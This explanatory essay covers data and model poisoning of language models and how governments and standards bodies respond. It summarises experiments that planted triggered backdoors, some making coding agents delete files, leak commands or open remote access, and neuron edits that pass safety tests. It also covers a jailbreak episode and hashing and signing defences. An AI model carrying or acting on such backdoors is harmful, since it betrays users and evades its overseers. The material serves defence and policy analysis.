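# Oversight, transparency and governance against attacks on AI training data

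## How training data is attacked and who is harmed

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the resulting AI model behave as an attacker wants. Security researchers were attacking simple learning systems this way by 2012. The subject has grown with large language models, which learn from text that developers collect in bulk from the public web. It has become more pressing as people let these models run commands on their computers as well as answer questions.

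The attacker acts during training, perhaps months before release, and doesn't need access to the finished product. Several parties usually stand between the attacker and the harm: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds it into a product or service, and the user who relies on its output. People who have never used the system can also be harmed. If a poisoned coding assistant writes a flaw into a bank's software, the bank's customers may lose money.

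### How a model learns and where attackers get in

A language model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of web pages, books and computer code, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour with smaller and more carefully chosen data. They include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for successful attempts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Many publish them, so a company with a modest budget can download a capable model and train it a little further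 for its own purposes.

A model learns its behaviour from training data rather than from rules that someone has written down. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on threats to American AI systems, notes that a security tool can flag an altered line of code in ordinary software, but poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious mark.

The easiest way to attack training data is through the public web, where anyone can publish a page or a code repository. The attacker has little control over whether the text is used in training, because the developer may never collect it or may filter it out. Banerjee and Aarne describe this approach as "spray and pray". Developers also buy data, download shared datasets, hire contractors to write examples and use other models to generate them. An attacker who compromises any of these sources gets closer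 to the later, smaller stages of training. Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers can also be used in training.

An attacker can take a more direct route by publishing a ready-made checkpoint. Corrupting a component that others build on is called model poisoning, and here the attacker controls the training completely. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can publish a modified checkpoint with an attractive claim about its abilities, and that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of hidden behaviour. Malware in a model file is a different problem, since it runs when someone loads the file. Microsoft recommends traditional software security and malware scanners as the first defence against it. A scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect a poisoned model, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights.

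Attackers can also be insiders. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company to reach it, and an insider can also see which checks the data must pass. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. In the extreme case, the attacker is the developer itself, as when a company's leadership secretly trains a model to favour the company.

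Whether that last case violates integrity depends on what the term means. It comes from information security, where the other two goals are confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running). An AI system has integrity if nobody has changed its data or model secretly or without authority. A chief executive who orders a hidden bias has authority in the ordinary sense, but the secrecy still violates integrity. A broader term, training-time compromise, covers any hidden change to a model through its data, code or weights before release, whoever makes it.

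### What an attacker can plant

The crudest result is sabotage, which makes a model less capable, slower or less reliable. General sabotage tends to show up in routine performance tests, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would invest in it until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure. Sabotage confined to one subject is harder to notice, as in Alber and colleagues' study of models trained on medical misinformation.

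Broad bias is a slant that appears across many conversations. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes how experimenters deliberately gave models a fondness for a person, a religion or a country. The effect carried over to several unrelated families of models even after the experimenters had filtered out the samples that mentioned the favoured subject. Banerjee and Aarne regard bias as the least worrying form of subversion, because an evaluator can expose it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. This seems right for slants that evaluators expect, such as sympathy for a particular government, but such questioning is less likely to expose a preference nobody has thought to test, such as one for a brand of insurance.

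A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or some feature of the setting where the model is working. Researchers have built backdoors many times, at every stage of training, and the behaviours range from producing nonsense text to writing insecure code.

The most serious possibility is a secret loyalty, in which a model works for an attacker persistently, without waiting for a trigger, and adapts its behavior to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a forecast. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme on anyone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. Models have become much more capable since, so that judgment is less reassuring now. But the experiments described below planted triggered actions and fixed preferences,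 which fall far short of planning on an attacker's behalf.

### How much poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker needed to control as a percentage of the training data. Earlier work had shown that controlling 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough to plant a backdoor. On this view, scale would protect the largest models, because 0.1% of their training data is still a very large amount of text.

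Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated every run three times, which made 72 models in total.

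The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of what the smallest model read in a standard training run and 0.00016% of what the largest read. The largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

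The same pattern held in smaller experiments. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In fine-tuning, the team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attacker's success. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though few people have studied how practical that would be. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 documents.

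Banerjee and Aarne take Souly and colleagues' result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. This is a natural extrapolation, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic post-training that commercial models go through, and in their language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a specific context, needs more poisoned data.

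A year later, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned each into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor survived even though the post-training was entirely clean. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92% of trials when the trigger was present, and the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%. Syros and colleagues report that these rates correspond to 500,000 and 2,500 poisoned documents. Even the lower count is ten times the well-known figure of 250 documents, which is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. It would be a mistake to cite 250 as the number needed for a dangerous backdoor.

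### The DeepSeek R1 episode

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much thinner. The most frequently cited case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The primary account is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post from early February 2025. The pseudonymous Pliny collects jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and had posted them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a user asked R1 to behave in the manner of Pliny's work, the model dropped its restrictions, reportedly without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned from the GitHub collection. They add that a participant in online discussions predicted in July 2024 that it would take about six months for such planted text to affect a new model.

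The evidence is too weak to treat this story as an established attack in the wild, as Banerjee and Aarne do. Figueroa and Pliny inferred the cause from the model's behaviour and never examined the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. A successful jailbreak is poor evidence of poisoning when a model's safeguards are already weak. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that researchers bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek's models at significant rates with little or no specialised knowledge. Pliny was also widely discussed online, so a model trained on ordinary commentary about jailbreaking might have responded the same way.

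A similar case from the same weeks adds to the doubt. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text planted on the web months earlier. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, that attack went through the model's search tool. The model found the planted text while answering, so the text didn't need to be in its training data. If R1 really was offline, search can't explain its case, but the two cases look much alike from the outside.

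Pliny's text probably reached R1's training data, as a great deal of public text does, and it may have contributed to the result. Settling this would require searching the training data for the collection or training a second copy of the model without it, which DeepSeek could do but its users cannot.

### Coding agents

Poisoned training data can do more harm when a model can act. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's machine, often with the user's own permissions, so a backdoor can let an attacker do whatever the user could do. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft's security researchers on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which appeared the same month and contains detailed measurements.

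In those experiments, Syros and colleagues used two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They planted backdoors that deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The trigger could be in material the agent came across while doing an innocent task. On software projects that were not in the training data, the highest success rate was 96.2%. Without the trigger, the harmful action never appeared in eleven of the twelve main test conditions, and it appeared in 5% of trials in the twelfth.

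The backdoored models still mostly performed well, so someone choosing between models by published scores could easily pick a poisoned one. Planting the backdoor lowered each model's scores on standard coding tests by several points, but further training on ordinary tasks recovered much of that loss without weakening the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with 35.6% on a test of terminal work, compared with 31.0% for its clean counterpart, and 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 42.9%. The larger model recovered less on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 47.3% compared with 54.3% for its clean counterpart, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

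The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the whole fine-tuning process. The attack never worked on unfamiliar code when poisoned examples amounted to 10% or less of the clean data, and it needed a far larger share to work reliably. It would therefore have worked for someone who fine-tuned a model themselves and published the checkpoint, but not for someone who slipped a few examples into another person's fine-tuning set.

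An attacker with access to a model's stored weights may not need training data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper by editing fewer than ten neurons, the model's small computing units. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the altered model passes standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. Attackers could get the necessary access through a compromised account or storage system, so companies that build their own models are exposed along with those that download them. Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct changes to weights as a lower priority because such changes leave clear traces, which is fair for the crude alterations they had in mind. Microsoft's researchers say that AI agents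 can spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, which a user may not have.

A backdoor that barely works when planted can also grow stronger during later training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports attacks that succeeded between 0 and 0.2% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning, so a developer who tested the model only at that stage would have seen almost no sign of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its data and reward rules untouched, then raised the success rate to between 40 and 98% on tasks like those in training and to between 13 and 30% on others. The poisoned examples had taught the model to consult an outside service that the attacker controlled. Because the attacker could make the service always answer correctly, consulting it earned higher rewards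 than the model's own attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The attack could also leave lasting preferences for particular brands.

Coding agents also add ordinary criminals to the list of likely attackers, because a backdoor that leaks commands and opens a machine to remote control looks like something a thief would pay for. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, consider states the most likely attackers and set ordinary criminals aside, because they think corrupting a model brings in little money compared with ransomware or theft.

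### Why users cannot check for themselves

Suppose a user has had a thousand ordinary conversations with a model and found nothing wrong. How much safer should that user feel? By Bayes' rule, the evidence changes the odds that the model is compromised by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{ordinary answers} \mid \text{compromised})}{P(\text{ordinary answers} \mid \text{clean})}.$$

For a well-made backdoor whose trigger never came up, this fraction is close to one, so the thousand good answers barely change the odds. Guessing the trigger is impractical. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of just ten lower-case letters, and the trigger could equally be a date or a kind of project.

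Biased answers carry some evidence of the bias, but one person sees too few of them to notice it. A single recommendation of a particular brand is unremarkable. The pattern is visible only to someone who can compare thousands of answers and already suspects that brand.

Most users and many deployers have only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read the replies. White-box access also lets an inspector examine the model's weights and internal workings. This allows more kinds of test, but the inspector still has to interpret billions of unlabelled numbers.

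A developer caught shipping a backdoored model would badly damage its reputation, and Banerjee and Aarne grant that this gives companies a reason to care. They still expect market incentives alone to produce too little research and engineering. An outage loses revenue the same day, whereas a hidden compromise loses none until someone finds it, and customers will hardly pay extra for a quality they cannot observe. Concern for reputation is the weakest deterrent when the developer planted the behaviour itself and expects nobody to find out.

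Governance proposals try to assign checking to people who can see more than users can. Some rely on provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, can tie such a record to an exact dataset or checkpoint. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. An AI bill of materials lists, in machine-readable form, the data, models and software that went into a system. Other proposals would have developers publish some of this material, or would give independent testers the access that users lack. Any test for poisoned data should be judged by both its detection rate, the share of poisoned items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Other measures restrict what a model can do unsupervised,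 on the assumption that some compromises will get through.

Nearly all of these measures require the developer to spend money, give up secrecy or accept inconvenience, which is the usual argument for making them compulsory. In the European Union, much of the detail of such rules is in technical documents called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

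## The case for legal duties on developers

Users cannot check a model for themselves, but its developer can examine the data, control who changes it and test every checkpoint. Supporters of legal duties therefore argue that the law should require the developer to do this work. Many lawyers who study accidents would place the burden on the "least-cost avoider", their term for the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a thousand customers each tried to check the same model, they would repeat one another's work with much worse tools.

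A developer has some reason to check anyway, because a scandal would cost it business. Suppose a check costs $C$ and lowers the probability of releasing a compromised model by $d$. If outsiders discover a compromise with probability $q$, and discovery costs the developer $L$, the check pays for itself only when

$$d \times q \times L > C.$$

This inequality leaves out harm to other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the check costs $2 million and lowers the probability of a compromise by one percentage point. A compromise has a 50% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the developer $300 million. The check would save the developer an expected $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. If a compromise would cost everyone else $1 billion, the check would have prevented $10 million of expected harm to them.

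Fines only partly correct this. A regulator can impose them only after someone discovers the compromise, so the same $q$ reduces the expected fine too. This favours rules that require specific precautions in advance, because an inspector can tell whether a developer checked its data even if nobody ever finds a poisoned document in it.

Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards for the United States. They argue that companies could then choose protections that fit their own risks, and that government purchasing could reward adoption without rigid rules that might stifle innovation. They also know of no technique for detecting several of the subtler kinds of poisoning, which suggests a problem for compulsory rules, because no developer can guarantee that a model is free of poison. Developers could comply with a law that requires only reasonable effort, as the European Union mostly does,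 but enforcing it would require some way to tell real effort from paperwork.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies many of its most detailed duties to systems it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide to recent amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of these systems. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI built into products that already have to meet European safety law.

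The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 10* governs how developers collect, label and clean the data behind these systems, and where that data comes from. Developers must check for gaps in the data and for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

The article doesn't mention deliberate tampering, but it still helps. A developer who knows where every dataset came from is more likely to spot a suspicious one, and checking for bias might reveal a crude slant. However, representativeness and suitable statistical properties are judged across a whole dataset, so a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions of clean ones would hardly change them.

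The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including data poisoning and model poisoning.

Suppose a company trains a tool to rank job applications, using past applications bought from a data broker. To prevent poisoning, it could choose the broker carefully and limit who can edit the files. To detect poisoning, it could look for odd clusters of records or test whether an irrelevant phrase raises a candidate's ranking. If it found poisoning, it might respond by withdrawing the tool, and it could resolve the problem by removing the bad records and retraining from an earlier checkpoint. Control means limiting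 the damage from an attack that succeeds, for instance by having a person review rejected applications.

The words "where appropriate" let the company fit these measures to the system. A manufacturer that trains a fault detector only on readings from its own sealed sensors could reasonably do less about poisoned web pages than a company that trains on text from the internet. The system must still be resilient, and the measures must suit the risks. But the company is the first to judge what is appropriate, and it has an interest in finding expensive measures unnecessary. A regulator may have to dispute that judgment years later, with less knowledge of the system.

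The AI Act's main provision on poisoning refers to unauthorised third parties, which leaves a larger gap. The phrase plainly covers a hacker who alters a dataset. It less clearly covers an employee who misuses legitimate access, and it doesn't naturally describe a chief executive who orders a hidden bias. Such an order may break other rules, but this provision treats the developer as the victim of the attack.

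### Who must comply, and from when

The Act puts these duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model is therefore a provider, even though it never trained that model. (The Act's "deployer" is the organisation that uses the finished tool, such as the employer, rather than the company that builds it.)

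The argument that the law should oblige those who can see the training is weaker for the provider of a recruitment tool built on another developer's model. The provider may have only black-box access to that model, which leaves it little better able than the employer to check the training. Supporters of a legal duty can reply that the provider has more bargaining power than an individual user and can refuse to buy from a developer who offers no evidence of checks. The duty also gives the provider a reason to avoid anonymous checkpoints, because regulators can easily find the company that built on one, even if they cannot reach the person who uploaded it.

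Many of the systems that make poisoning dangerous are outside both high-risk groups. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can delete files or run commands on a programmer's machine. Articles 10 and 15 therefore mostly don't cover the danger shown in experiments where backdoored agents leaked commands and gave attackers remote access.

The high-risk duties are also not in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A company that releases a stand-alone tool in November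 2027 could keep selling it without the anti-poisoning measures in Article 15, as long as the design stays much the same.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 is more relevant to the argument for legal duties, because it applies to the companies that train large models. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

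That threshold excludes the models in most published poisoning experiments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned would have needed about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 1/500 of the threshold. A 9-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two that Syros and colleagues turned into backdoored coding agents, would reach the threshold only after training on about 185 trillion tokens. Attackers can easily modify and publish such small models, so the threshold leaves out much of the supply chain.

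Companies above the threshold must test their models, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. They must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't mention data poisoning, but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports reading the cybersecurity duty to include training. Of the three articles, only Article 55 is currently binding. Its obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

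A voluntary code sets out the details of the legal duty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that independent experts prepared the code and that companies can sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that does not sign still has the legal duty and must show compliance in another adequate way.

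The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deals with poisoned data in one line of Appendix 4.4. Signatories must reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The line is under the heading of insider threats, which here include sabotage by AI models. This requirement fills part of the gap in Article 15. But the chapter doesn't specify how much of the data a company should examine, what signs it should look for, or what detection and false positive rates would be good enough. A company could therefore claim to have followed it whether it searched for a few known phrases or spent months examining every source.

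The same appendix is much more exact about theft. Signatories must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated chip and review at least every six months who has access. Engineers already know how to do these things, so the drafters could specify them. There is no comparably settled method for finding poisoned data, and a precise rule might have locked in a bad one. But the vague wording on poisoning will make it hard for a regulator to prove that a company's checks were too weak.

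A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's specialist regulator. In the report, it must also name the kinds of attacker it is defending against and explain how its measures are meant to stop them. These reports may do more good than the line on tampering, because officials can compare several companies' reports, which a model's buyers and users cannot do. If one company described a serious programme for checking data and another gave the subject only a sentence, officials could press the second to explain the difference.

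The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption shows how much the drafters had theft in mind, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes no sense for poisoning, because the existence of a better model doesn't protect the users of a compromised one. As downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover more of the closed models that people still rely on.

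The chapter also lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, and the exemption doesn't affect that passage. This measure is meant to keep out material that might teach a model undesirable tendencies. It could catch some poisoned text by accident, but attackers will try to write text that looks harmless.

### How standards turn the duty into tests

Article 15 contains no tests, so a company preparing for 2027 needs something more concrete. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. Under the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), the company first describes the system's circumstances and the assets it needs to protect. It then identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result.

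The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided by the five verbs in Article 15. A later part on verification includes events in the system's life that should prompt new tests, a clause on "poisoning resistance testing" and another on the criteria for an acceptable result. This is a real improvement on the Code's single line because it connects a particular threat to a measure, a test and a written record that an inspector can ask to see.

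One way to test resistance to poisoning, recommended by Banerjee and Aarne, is to plant known malicious samples and see whether the developer's filters catch them. This would give the developer a detection rate, and running the filters on clean data would give a false positive rate. But the detection rate covers only the kinds of poison the tester thought to plant. A filter that catches every planted sample of insecure code may miss text that biases the model toward one company.

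The draft's clauses on poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria each take up less than a page, so neither can contain very elaborate requirements. The introduction says that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. A provider may use an alternative to a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, but must justify it in the technical documentation. The draft is therefore mostly a standard for careful procedure, although its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure works. A company could follow the standard and still ship a model with a backdoor, and once the standard has official status, the law would presume that company to be in compliance.

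The draft standard's definitions are usefully broader than the Act's. Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, whereas the draft also counts corrupted data that a system retrieves while answering. The draft would have covered the attack on Alibaba's Qwen model through its search tool if that tool had been part of a high-risk system. Its definition of model poisoning includes direct changes to a model's parameters, so it covers an attacker who edits a few neurons without touching the training data. Like the Act, however, the draft mainly addresses attacks by outsiders, and it leaves conventional security, such as protecting the company's network, to other standards.

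The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, gave 15 July as the deadline for comments, and the standards catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Companies that follow the finished standard won't be presumed compliant until the EU's Official Journal cites it. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the first AI standard to reach that stage, on 19 October 2026. EN 18286 covers quality management, so it doesn't settle what a company must do about poisoning.

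Pressure to finish quickly may affect the quality of the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that their AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments held for the next version. They called the step exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any weakness in its poisoning tests that experts pointed out last summer will not be fixed until the second edition, and companies could rely on the first in the meantime.

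It also matters who writes the tests, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that will have to pass them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Elected legislators chose the words "where appropriate", but technical committees will largely decide what those words mean in practice, and outsiders have found the committees' work hard to follow.

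### British and American guidance

Britain started with a voluntary code. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning as one reason AI needs security rules separate from those for ordinary software. Under the code, developers should record where they obtained public training data, because they may learn of an attack only after training. The government intended from the start for the code to become the basis of an international standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

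That standard is now ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It isn't limited to the EU's high-risk categories, so a company that makes coding agents could adopt it, and a customer could make it binding on that company by contract. But the standard doesn't create a legal duty by itself, and a company that follows it gains no presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the Official Journal cites the standard for that purpose.

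In the United States, the main source of guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose recommendations are voluntary. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives developers a common vocabulary for poisoning and describes the available defences and their limits. Its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI recommends checking the origin and integrity of training data and analysing it for signs of poisoning before use. Appendix 4.4 of the European code is close in substance, but a signatory that skips the analysis must at least use an alternative and explain it to a regulator.

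Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to go further and define three levels of protection based on the kind of attacker a company can withstand. They borrow the scale from a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights.

| Level | Attackers | Typical team | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 people | Up to $1 million |
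| SL4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people for several years | Close to $1 billion |

The standards would cover the origin of data, access to it, multi-person approval of changes, and checks that the model in use is the one the company approved. NIST would begin with SL3 and add the higher levels as the technology matured. Banerjee and Aarne want the same standards to cover both tampering and theft, so that companies don't have to follow two competing sets of rules.

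Grading security by the attacker it can withstand is clearly more useful than a word like "appropriate". A government department can decide that it needs SL4 for intelligence work and SL3 for office software. It can also test whether a system meets its grade by permitting a team of the stated size and budget to attack it. The European code has a weaker version of this idea, which requires signatories to name the attackers they are defending against but lets each company choose them.

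The scale fits break-ins better than poisoned web pages. A large budget helps an attacker get into a guarded network, whereas publishing a few hundred documents costs almost nothing. Taken literally, even SL3 would require a developer to withstand a lone hobbyist who posts poisoned text on public sites, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that detecting well-disguised poison is an unsolved problem. NIST could start with SL3 only if that level required good control over who can access the data and a much weaker guarantee about what the data contains.

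### China's sampling rules

China regulates the content of training data more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to use lawful sources and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy and diversity of their data. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical thresholds. A company should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. It should also have people inspect at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole training set, and at least 96% of them must pass. Automated checks should cover at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason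 to follow it when they prepare the security assessments that regulators expect.

These thresholds give inspectors something that the European texts lack, a number that a company either meets or misses. They were written to keep banned and harmful content out of chatbots, however, and they work poorly against poisoning. If a fraction $p$ of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

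$$1 - (1 - p)^{4000}.$$

In Souly and colleagues' largest model, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If they were of ordinary length, the 4,000-item sample would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. Even if it did, the dataset would pass, because the rule allows up to 160 bad items in the sample. The automated checks would cover about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but a filter built to find illegal content is unlikely to flag a harmless-looking phrase followed by gibberish.

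## The case for recording and proving how a model was trained

An inspector who samples a finished dataset will probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. Many security specialists would rather start with controls inside the organisation that handles the data. If a developer restricts who can change its data and keeps records that an intruder cannot rewrite, it can notice tampering by flagging any file that no longer matches the approved version, even if the contents look harmless.

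Good records also help after a successful attack, when the developer needs to know exactly what each model learned from. A permanent log may also deter insiders, who know that their names are in it.

### Protecting data from arrival to release

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set out much of this approach in *AI Data Security* (2025). Banerjee and Aarne cover similar material and say more about protecting filters and finished models.

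When data arrives, the developer first computes a hash of each file with a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The NSA guidance recommends signing a dataset on receipt and having anyone who later revises it sign the new version. It also recommends signatures that can resist quantum computers.

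Hashes can also protect data on its way to the developer. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses for pictures hosted on other people's sites. If a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the picture. The agencies say that an attacker could often buy enough domain names to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M. If whoever compiled the list included a hash of each picture, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

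This works because someone saw the original picture and recorded its hash. An ordinary web crawl has no such original to compare against, and a page can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons, so a changed hash is almost no evidence of tampering. For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. They also advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data to avoid it for now. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, since so much of their pre-training text comes from the public web.

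After signing the data, the developer must store it safely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. They would keep copies in several distant places and periodically hash them again. Under the NSA guidance, the developer records a lasting change to an item as a new database entry with a description of the change. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abandons the run and audits the whole database. The agencies accept that a developer may sometimes need to delete old material, so few real archives will be strictly append-only.

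None of this stops an employee who has permission to add data. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset, to the software that filters it, or to the model that customers use. An attacker would then have to deceive or recruit several people. A senior executive could still put pressure on all of them, though the log would at least record who approved what.

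Before training, the developer strips menus and advertisements from web pages, removes duplicates, drops text that looks low-quality and mixes the rest in chosen proportions. Any of these steps could remove poison or introduce it, so the developer logs each one, including the software version used. The log should also name the model that wrote any AI-generated text, because a model can pass hidden traits to another model trained on its output, even when that output appears unrelated to those traits. This works best when both models were built from the same base model.

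The filters are a target too, because an attacker who weakens one can send poisoned data through it later. Developers can watch for this with the same planted samples they use to measure a filter's detection rate. If a filter starts missing samples it used to catch, someone may have tampered with it. The developer has to label these samples privately and remove any that get through, or the test could poison the model.

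During training, the developer signs each checkpoint together with a description of its data, settings and test results. This protects against an attacker who trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and substitutes it for the real model. Before release, several people confirm that the model's hash matches the one they approved. After release, the developer keeps checking the copy on its servers against that hash.

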